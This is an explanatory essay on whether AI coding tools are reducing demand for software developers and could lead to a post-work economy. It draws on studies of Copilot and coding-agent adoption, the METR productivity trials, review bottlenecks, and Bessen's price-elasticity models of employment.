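# AI, software work and the prospect of a post-work economy

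## What is a post-work economy, and what does software have to do with it?

In a post-work economy, most working-age adults do no paid work and live well on income from other sources. No large economy has ever operated this way. The idea is old. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that a fifteen-hour working week would be enough within a century. Interest in the idea has returned because artificial intelligence (AI) now does work that until recently only trained people could do. Would that lead to an economy with little need for most people's labour, and if so, what would those people live on?

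Software is the natural place to look for early evidence because software developers (everyone whose job is mainly to build or maintain software) took up AI early and use it heavily. *AI and Coder Employment*, by the US Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026), reports that computer and mathematical occupations made up 3.4% of the US workforce but accounted for more than a third of queries to Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in data from early 2025. Nearly all of those queries were about programming. A year later, coding was still the top use of Claude, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Claude is an extreme case, since only 4.2% of prompts to the rival chatbot ChatGPT were about programming, but surveys of workers also put computer occupations at the top for AI use. Crane and Soto conclude that if AI substantially changes the job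 market, the change should appear first among people who write code.

Adoption has also been fast. In January 2023 GitHub, which stores and tracks developers' code, launched a version of its AI assistant Copilot for large organisations. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found that 62% of 5,425 big software-using firms had adopted it by June 2025. Copilot began as a tool that suggests code as a person types. Newer tools, known as coding agents, take an instruction in ordinary language and write, run and correct the code themselves. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its own agent spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

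Software work also leaves better records than work in most other professions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) draws on 300 million logged events from 718 firms, including code changes, project tickets and calendar entries.

The official occupations of computer programmer and software developer together made up about 1.7% of US jobs in 2022, by Crane and Soto's count, so the country would be far from post-work even if all those jobs disappeared. Software matters here as an early case of AI changing work in ways that might spread to other occupations.

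### Three things that "the end of work" can mean

Arguments about the end of work often conflate work that machines can do, work that no longer earns a living wage, and work that people can afford to refuse. A job can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

A machine's ability to do a task does not in itself change anyone's job. AI could in theory speed up authorising prescription refills, but when Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory looked for that use of Claude in March 2026, they found none. Legal limits, specialised software and the need for a human check can all keep people from using AI for work it could do. The Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues on similar grounds in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

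Whether work earns a living wage depends on prices. Suppose a freelancer writes product descriptions for $50 each, and an AI service starts selling passable ones for 50 cents. The freelancer writes as well as before, but few clients will now pay enough to live on, even if the AI's descriptions are worse.

Whether people can afford to refuse work depends on what other money they have. Someone with a large inheritance can turn down a job that no machine can do, while someone with no savings often has to accept a job even if a machine could do it better. The philosopher Delaflor, in *There is no post-work society, only a post-survival one*, wants everyone to be guaranteed food, shelter, healthcare and energy, so that survival no longer depends on wages. People would then take jobs for reasons such as ambition, meaning or status.

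A post-work economy and mass unemployment both leave large numbers of adults without jobs, but in a post-work economy people are able to refuse work. An unemployed person, in the usual statistical sense, wants a job and has not found one, and in mass unemployment no other income replaces the lost wages. *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites evidence that prolonged unemployment also harms physical and mental health and ranks among the most stressful events in life. It is disputed how much of that harm would remain if income were secure and nobody expected to have a job.

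The definition covers only paid work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, plenty of work is not employment, and some of it is unpaid, such as raising children, caring for the ill or volunteering for a charity. A post-work economy could contain a great deal of this unpaid work. Some writers also use "post-work" more loosely, for a society in which far fewer people have paid work, hours fall sharply and people value work less. A country where everybody had a two-day working week might qualify in this loose sense but would not in the strict one, because most adults would still earn wages.

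### The five conditions

Five conditions lead from automated coding to a post-work economy:

1. AI does most software work.
2. Demand for developers falls as a result.
3. The same happens in other knowledge work and in physical work.
4. No new work absorbs people at wages they accept.
5. Income reaches people by a route other than wages.

Each can fail independently. Chen and Stratton give a reason to be careful about saying that AI does most software work, even if it writes most of the code. In their data, coding agents raised coding productivity, but human reviewers took longer, asked for revisions more often and wrote more comments, so part of the gain did not carry through to the finished software.

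Demand for developers may hold up even if AI does nearly all software work. TPRI, a research group at Boston University, notes that better tools have for decades reduced the labour needed to produce a given amount of software (TPRI, 2026). As software became cheaper and better, buyers wanted far more of it, and the number of developers rose.

Software might also be a special case. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, the economist Furman (2026) gives an example of how AI could spread to other knowledge work. He believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35-person Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it at the White House. This is only his judgement of one small office, and he adds that whether AI *should* replace such staff is a different question. AI is further from taking over physical work. In Anthropic's March 2026 data, 30% of US workers, including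 cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had jobs whose tasks hardly appeared in Claude usage.

The people AI displaces may then find new kinds of work. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites findings that new occupations added to employment in earlier waves of technology, particularly where the technology helped workers instead of replacing them. If no such work appears, whether people receive an income some other way depends on who owns the machines and on what governments tax and pay out. If the first four conditions hold but people don't receive that income, the result is mass unemployment.

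The conditions are linked, however. Very capable AI would make several of them more likely at once. The wage people will accept also depends on their other income. Someone with a comfortable income from elsewhere will turn down a job that someone facing eviction would take, so a generous payment makes it harder for new work to draw people back. Even so, all five conditions have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

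### Task, exposure, labour demand and labour share

A *task* is one piece of the work that makes up a job. Writing a function (a small block of code that does one thing) is a task, and so is agreeing with a client on what the program should do. An AI could take over the first without taking over the second. Crane and Soto found that the US government's task list for software developers consists mostly of things like designing software and meeting clients, which makes it look as though developers hardly code. They think the list is misleading, since developers describe their own duties quite differently, so a study that relied on it would badly misjudge what AI could take over.

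AI's effect on employment also depends on how its abilities are spread across a job's tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) studied the years 2010 to 2023 and found that employers wanted less human labour for tasks that AI could do. But where AI could do only a few of a job's many tasks, workers shifted their effort to the others, and the overall effect on employment was modest.

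*AI exposure* is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is being used to do. On one common scale, a task scores 1 if a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could at least double its speed unaided, 0.5 if that would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Take a job with half its hours in tasks that score 1, 30% in tasks that score 0.5 and 20% in tasks that score 0. Weighted by time, its exposure is

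0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

Anthropic's economists combine this scale with records of actual use. They count a task only if there is enough work-related use of Claude for it, and they give full weight where Claude does the task outright and half weight where it assists a person. AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but measured coverage in March 2026 was 33%, and 75% for computer programmers alone. These figures are not forecasts of job losses, since a high score is compatible with workers getting more done.

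*Labour demand* is how much human work employers want to hire at a given wage. If a new tool doubles the speed of a firm's ten developers and customers want the same amount of software as before, the firm needs only five developers, so its labour demand halves. If the lower cost lets the firm cut its price and orders triple, it needs fifteen. Labour demand can also fall without dismissals, when a firm stops replacing people who leave.

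The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to people for their work; most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares. If a country's income is $100 and $60 of that is pay, the labour share is 60%. If AI then doubles income to $200 and total pay stays at $60, the share drops to 30%. Workers as a group are no poorer, but none of the extra $100 has gone to them as pay.

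### How researchers look for AI's effect on jobs

Researchers cannot observe the same labour market with and without AI, so most studies estimate AI's effect by comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, or firms that adopt AI earlier with firms that adopt it later.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracks each group's employment in the records of ADP, a large US payroll company, from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups had fallen by about 11% by June 2026, while in the other three it had grown by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

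The main weakness of this method is that exposed occupations differ from others in more than their exposure to AI. Brookings lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work and exposure to tariffs among the differences that could produce the same pattern. It also cites research showing that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release and around the time interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations. The gap they found remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, but it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence predates ChatGPT. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

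Researchers can remove some of these confusions. To avoid mistaking a slump in the technology industry for an effect of AI on coding, Crane and Soto calculate how many coders there would have been if coders had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) finds another reason for caution, which is that the usual exposure scores predict little about changes in job postings once it accounts for firms' own characteristics.

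Comparing firms avoids part of this problem because it uses actual adoption. Chen and Stratton, for instance, take the change in a firm after it adopts a coding tool and subtract the change over the same months in firms that have not yet adopted it. The main weakness is that firms choose when to adopt. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, firms adopt AI where they expect the highest returns, and a shortage of workers or rising wages can itself be the reason to invest. A growing firm may well buy AI tools and hire developers in the same year without one causing the other.

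In Raymond and Dillon's data, a simple before-and-after comparison links GitHub Copilot to a 1.8% rise in the number of software engineers, but the firms that adopted it had already been growing. To separate Copilot's effect from that growth, they used the dates when GitHub's contracts with large customers come up for review, which affect when firms adopt Copilot but are unrelated to their growth. These dates were fixed before Copilot existed, and GitHub can use each review to sell it. A review raised adoption over the next twelve months by 19.3 percentage points. Using only this variation in timing, Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut the hiring of technical staff by 36%, with no detectable change in departures. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the 1.8% rise, because it measures the rate of hiring rather than the number employed. It has a 95% confidence interval of 3%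 to 65% and applies only to firms whose adoption depended on the review date. Even with these limits, it is hard to reconcile with *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, a 2026 article that associates adoption with a 3–5% higher monthly chance of hiring software engineers. Raymond and Dillon have the stronger claim to have isolated Copilot's effect because they used the contract dates.

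Competition can distort even a well-timed comparison of firms with and without AI. If a firm with AI wins customers from a rival without it, the rival may cut developers, which makes AI look better for jobs than it is.

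## How much software work does AI do now?

For automated coding to lead to a post-work economy, AI would first have to do most software work. At Anthropic, AI already writes nearly all the code. But writing code is only part of a developer's job, and the evidence on the rest is more mixed.

### Inside the AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic filed with the US financial regulator to sell shares to the public. According to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. In the third quarter each engineer contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures appear in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the filing.

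Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from zero in February. Claude collaborates on about 90%, meaning that it does large parts of the work under close human direction. These estimates are less reliable than a count of code because they are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

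OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate depended heavily on the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs the finished model for users. These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers kept back tasks they expected an agent to fail, the success rate across all their work would be lower.

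Some of the largest jobs AI has done are rewrites of existing programs in another programming language. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from about 535,000 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, as Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer led most of that work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or about 15 cents a line, excluding salaries, and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

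Rewriting existing software suits AI unusually well, though. Unlike a team building a new product, engineers doing a rewrite can use the old program as a reference for what the new one has to do, and they can run the same tests on both to see whether they behave alike.

### Why the share of code is not the share of work

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of software work. The rest goes on understanding requirements, reviewing, debugging, meetings and documentation. Suppose that coding takes 30% of a project's time, and that AI cuts this part by 90% and changes nothing else. A project that used to take 100 hours then takes

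70 + 0.1 × 30 = 73 hours.

The developer works about 1.4 times as fast, even though AI does nearly all the coding. Better coding tools could add little, because the other 70 hours of work would remain even if coding took no time.

The amount of code is also a poor measure of what developers achieve. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. And when code costs almost nothing, people build things they would once have skipped.

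Researchers have tried to get around this by estimating the effort behind the code. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked at 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change that went into the program. By these estimates, on 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026, their output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. On three-quarters of the days, it would have taken less than 12 hours. The estimates are rough. For the median change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats the results as an upper limit on the time AI saved, since engineers without AI would have built less, or built it differently.

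Anthropic is making progress faster than before, but not 45 times as fast. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Its estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic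 in October 2026* (2026).

Even the 80% is in dispute. AI research needs compute (the chips, data centres and energy on which AI runs) as well as researchers, because somebody has to test the ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labour includes work by AI. If AI doubles the effective labour and compute stays the same, progress rises by only 46%, since 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Once he counts that extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

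This evidence suggests that a 45-fold rise in code can accompany a much smaller rise in what a company gets done. It doesn't give a figure for the share of software work that AI does, because progress in AI research is different from software output.

### Does AI make developers faster?

People still cite a METR trial from early 2025 as evidence that AI slows developers down. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects and could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI was saving them time, and on average they overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points.

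That result comes from tools that are now far out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who were also in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

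METR thinks the real gain was larger, because AI had become useful enough to distort the results. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, which would have shown a large gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

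With its trial in trouble, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately how much faster AI let them do their tasks and how much more valuable their work was as a result. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

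Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had judged AI's effect in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents put the gain in value at tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

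My reading of the evidence, which goes further than a trial report should, is that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding up most developers who used it, though nobody had measured well by how much.

### How much of the gain reaches finished software?

Firms may not finish more software even if their developers work faster. To find out whether they do, Chen and Stratton used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records follow the work of 700,000 people from the first lines of code to the finished feature, from January 2021 to March 2026.

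Chen and Stratton's comparison of earlier and later adopters works only if both groups would otherwise have developed alike. They argue this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some firms than at others, for reasons largely unrelated to how fast the firms are growing.

They study assistants, such as the early Copilot, separately from agents, and use three measures of coding. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a pull request is a larger batch of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review.

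| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three effects of agents are statistically significant, but only the effect on commits is significant for assistants. The estimates are averages across whole firms, including staff who never used the tools, so the effect on an active user is probably larger.

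Chen and Stratton then count finished work in two units, issues, which a team closes once the code is in use, and epics, which are whole projects or features. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but by too little to distinguish from zero. The estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%, while lines of code rose 30%. To check whether teams were taking on bigger issues rather than closing more of them, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average.

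They trace much of the loss to slower code review. If a team's reviewers can check 50 pull requests a week, a tool that raises weekly submissions from 50 to 60 adds ten to the queue each week, and the team still can't merge more than 50.

An earlier study by Faros AI, which also analyses engineering work, found the same pattern, but more extreme. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites its 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, but review time rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%. They did not release software measurably more often or more reliably. This is weaker evidence than Chen and Stratton's, since teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in many other ways.

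The effects on employment are less clear. Chen and Stratton find no significant change in total employment or the number of engineers after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. For firms with 1,000 employees, including 200 engineers, the estimates exclude an average loss of 30 employees but not an average loss of 27 engineers. The study is therefore good evidence against a collapse in developers' jobs by March 2026, but weak evidence against a moderate decline.

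### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that these bottlenecks will last. They describe software development as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering the result. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that more capable AI will not be enough on its own to automate the outer two.

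When a hospital wants a new system for booking appointments, somebody has to decide which patients get priority and what happens when a doctor falls ill. An AI can then write the program in an afternoon, but somebody still has to connect it to the patient records, make sure it works on a busy Monday, get the staff to use it and answer for it if it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that company bosses overrate AI because they see only the middle step, writing the program. A boss can build a quick prototype with AI without encountering the 90% of the work that turns it into a finished product.

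Chen and Stratton's results fit this account, but they don't show that the bottleneck is permanent. Reviewers sent back a larger share of changes after firms adopted agents, which suggests that some of the delay came from flaws in the code. Better models would reduce that delay by making fewer mistakes, but they would help much less if people have to review code because the firm wants a human to take responsibility for it. The data end in March 2026, so they can't separate these two explanations.

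AI also appears to be moving into the outer layers, and a task's layer is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. 金融界 reports that Claude now helps evaluate models and audit security at Anthropic, as well as writing code. OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs, which resembles the outer-layer work of keeping a delivered product running, than at writing inference code, which is squarely in the middle layer.

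Anthropic's figures also make it unlikely that people still review code as they used to. An engineer there who spent four hours a week reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would need 180 hours to review 45 times as much with the same care, and a week has only 168. Engineers must be checking most of the code less closely, or leaving much of the checking to AI. A hospital or a bank might not accept either, so other firms may be slower to follow. But firms could become willing to take more risk as AI's record improves.

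The argument is stronger for deciding what to build. A hospital can't run a test to find out which patients should come first, and a new product has no old program to serve as a guide, as there was for the rewrites of Bun and Copilot's agent. An AI can propose answers, but people still have to say what they want. That may not take many people, though. If deciding makes up a tenth of the work and AI eventually does the rest, a firm that builds the same amount of software needs only a tenth of its developers. To keep them all, it would have to find a use for ten times as much software.

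## Does cheaper software mean fewer developers?

Whether developers keep their jobs as AI speeds up their work depends largely on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If cutting the price of an app by 1% raises its sales by 1.5%, the elasticity is 1.5. Demand is elastic if this figure is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

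### From productivity to jobs

TPRI's director, the economist Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, shows with a few lines of algebra why 1 is the dividing line between gaining and losing jobs. Suppose that the amount of software people buy, Q, depends on its price, p:

Q = k·p^(−ε)

Here ε is the elasticity and k reflects the size of the market. A developer produces A units of software a year and earns w. If pay is the only cost and competition keeps the price down to cost, then

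p = w/A.

Making Q units takes L = Q/A developers. Combining the three equations gives

L = k·w^(−ε)·A^(ε−1),

so if pay and the size of the market stay the same, employment is proportional to A^(ε−1).

If AI doubles A, employment rises by 41% with an elasticity of 1.5 (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41) and falls by 29% with an elasticity of 0.5 (2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71). With an elasticity of 1, employment doesn't change. In this model all spending on software goes to developers' pay, so the number of jobs grows only if customers spend more in total. When the price halves, they must buy more than twice as much software for that to happen.

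Faster progress in AI is therefore not in itself worse for jobs. As Bessen points out in *Automation and jobs*, the elasticity of demand determines whether jobs grow or shrink, and productivity growth affects only how fast. Raymond and Dillon note that AI can also shift tasks between junior and senior staff, so the fall in hiring they found is the net result of several changes and doesn't measure the elasticity.

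### An elasticity above 1 may not be enough

The result is fragile because developers' pay is not the only cost of software. Suppose it makes up 60% of the cost, and the rest goes on things like computers, offices and marketing. Doubling developers' productivity then cuts the price only to

0.6/2 + 0.4 = 0.7

of its old level. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by a factor of 0.7^(−1.5) ≈ 1.71. Each developer now makes twice as much, so the industry needs 1.71/2 ≈ 0.85 times as many, a fall of about 15%. To keep them all, the elasticity would have to be about 1.94.

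Bigger productivity gains make the problem worse, because the price can't fall below 40% of its old level unless the other costs fall too.

| Developers' productivity | Jobs if pay is the whole cost | Jobs if pay is 60% of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +41% | −15% |
| 10 times | +216% | −68% |
| 100 times | +900% | −96% |

Both columns use an elasticity of 1.5. The figures in the last column are too pessimistic if AI also makes marketing and customer support cheaper, and too optimistic if the AI itself is expensive to run.

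Sellers may also keep part of the saving as profit. If they keep half of it in the first example, the price falls only to 0.85, sales rise by 28%, and 36% of the jobs disappear. This matters less when a firm builds software for its own use, because it gets the whole saving. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most software engineers work in-house at companies outside the software industry.

### Cotton, steel and cars

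The elasticity can also change as a product gets cheaper. Bessen's main evidence comes from the US cotton, steel and car industries, where jobs grew for decades alongside automation and then declined. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Later, productivity kept rising but employment fell. US makers of broadwoven textiles had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of that decline, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

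By Bessen's rough estimates, the elasticity of demand for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

The explanation is that people buy for their most valuable uses first. In the early nineteenth century, Bessen writes, the average adult had one set of clothing, so cheaper cloth filled a large need. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets and cloth already covered their furniture and windows, so further price cuts increased sales only a little.

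The same could happen with software. Suppose a company can think of 100 new programs each year, worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $100,000, and buys those worth more than they cost. A developer earns $80,000 a year, and pay is the only cost.

| Time to make one program | Price | Programs bought | Developers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $80,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 months | $40,000 | 60 | 30 |
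| 3 months | $20,000 | 80 | 20 |
| 6 weeks | $10,000 | 90 | 11 |

The first halving of the price triples purchases and creates ten jobs. The next two halvings eliminate nineteen jobs, because the company has already bought most of what it wants. Bessen shows that many common distributions of the values produce this rise and fall in jobs.

His model closely fits the history of all three industries, but three is a small sample, and he warns that markets for AI might not resemble them. New products can also create uses that nobody anticipated. Cotton took a century or more to reach saturation, but developers can't count on having that long. In the table, saturation depends on how far the price has fallen, and AI could cut the price of software much faster than power looms cut the price of cloth.

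### What the US figures say about software

In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) argues that software is still in the phase where automation adds jobs. He measures productivity as the value of US software output, adjusted for price changes, divided by the number of developers. Productivity grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Real output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so the number of developers rose. It reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out.

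Bessen notes that output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025 while employment grew, and infers that demand for software is elastic. He therefore sees no reason why AI that made developers 50% more productive wouldn't add jobs too.

These figures show that productivity and employment can both grow quickly at the same time. They are weaker evidence that cheaper software caused the job growth, because demand may have risen for other reasons, such as higher incomes or the spread of smartphones, which would raise k in the formula. Productivity rose 150% over 22 years, or about 4.3% a year. If prices fell at that rate and the fall explains all the growth in output, the elasticity is about 2.1. But if demand would have grown by 5% a year even at constant prices, a figure invented for illustration, the elasticity is just under 1. In that case, better tools slightly reduced the number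 of developers, but growth in demand from other causes more than made up for it.

Software output is also hard to measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) points out that US national accounts value the software firms build for themselves by what they pay their developers. If a bank's developers use AI to build twice as much for the same pay, recorded output doesn't change. If Bessen's series includes such software, it could miss part of AI's effect. Bessen also calls the faster productivity growth since 2022 only suggestive, because it covers just three years.

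Even on Bessen's figures, the number of developers grows only if output grows faster than productivity. If output keeps growing by 9.3% a year, the number of developers grows by about 5% a year when productivity grows by 3.9%, and by about 3% when productivity grows by 6.0%. If productivity grows by more than 9.3% a year, the number of developers falls unless output also grows faster.

### How much more software do people want?

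Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is far from its limit. Nearly all mental work benefits from software, a modern car runs roughly a hundred million lines of code, and people now use AI to make small one-off tools that were never worth building before. They contrast this with food, where demand is limited by how much people can eat, so farming lost most of its workers when it became more productive.

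A long list of possible uses doesn't make demand elastic, though. Many of the tools people now build for themselves are worth building only because they cost almost nothing, and their makers would never have paid a developer to build them. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) similarly argues that cheaper software makes new applications worthwhile, but that whether demand grows proportionally more than the price falls is an open empirical question.

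Some early evidence on consumer apps is discouraging. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked new applications on the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four platforms, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users.

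Saturated demand could explain this, but so could a flood of bad apps, or good ones that people haven't discovered yet. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Their data also leave out the software that companies make for internal use, where there may be much more unmet demand than there is for consumer apps. A hospital, for example, may have wanted a better booking system for ten years.

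*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* estimates that the elasticity of demand for AI models is just above 1 in the short run. It suggests limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. Demand for software may differ, but if it were similarly elastic, developers would lose jobs in the example where pay is 60% of the cost. The long-run figure could well be higher. Crane and Soto think an elastic response is more likely over a longer period, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products.

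Even if demand is elastic, the people who build the extra software may not be developers. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build what it needed in-house. There is no sign yet of a general move away from buying software. Packaged software's share of US software investment rose from 46.3% in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. But if an accountant builds a tool that the firm would once have bought, that work no longer goes to a developer.

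Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this to happen on a large scale. They note that people had similar hopes for FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, but that professionals kept doing the work because the hard part was exercising good judgement and taking responsibility for the result. The precedent is weaker than it looks, since those languages required users to write exact instructions, while a coding agent accepts a request in ordinary language and can ask for missing details. Still, an accountant who can have an agent build a tool may not be able to tell whether it is secure.

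### When demand stops creating jobs

All of these arguments assume that each new piece of software takes some human work. If AI does every task, including deciding what to build and checking the result, there are no jobs for developers, however much software people buy. Bessen acknowledged this limit in 2019 but thought it was distant. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. He restricted his argument to the next ten or twenty years and based it partly on the fact that the AI of the time failed badly at many things people do. That reason is weaker now, but in his 2026 report he still expects developers to be necessary in the near future, to design new products and to verify that the software works as intended.

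Growth in developers' jobs would not show that AI is far from doing everything. In the simple model with an elasticity of 1.5, cutting the human work in each program to 1% of its old level multiplies jobs by ten, but cutting it to zero eliminates them. Other costs and saturated demand would probably make the decline earlier and more gradual, but employment is still a poor guide to how close AI is to this limit.

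A better guide is how much the remaining human steps limit output. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. From this gap they estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If the two inputs had equal weight, unlimited AI output would raise final output by only 26% at this elasticity (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). If later studies found a much higher elasticity, or releases growing as fast as commits, that would suggest people were no longer much of a bottleneck.

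The Craft suite, an open-source project from autumn 2026, is an early test. Its contributors set out to recreate twelve commercial programs, including Photoshop, Word and Excel. According to Malo and colleagues, the project reached 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, and its AI agents are instructed to consult a human only about licensing, publishing or secrets. But the project's own roadmaps rate the typical application as 50% ready for real work. It would be strong evidence that fewer developers are needed if applications like these became fully dependable and stayed that way for years, through security flaws and changing requirements, without developers maintaining them. It would also be strong evidence if hospitals and banks deployed AI's software changes without human review and had no more failures than before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the lack of data on poorly supervised AI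 in high-stakes work one of the most serious gaps in the evidence.

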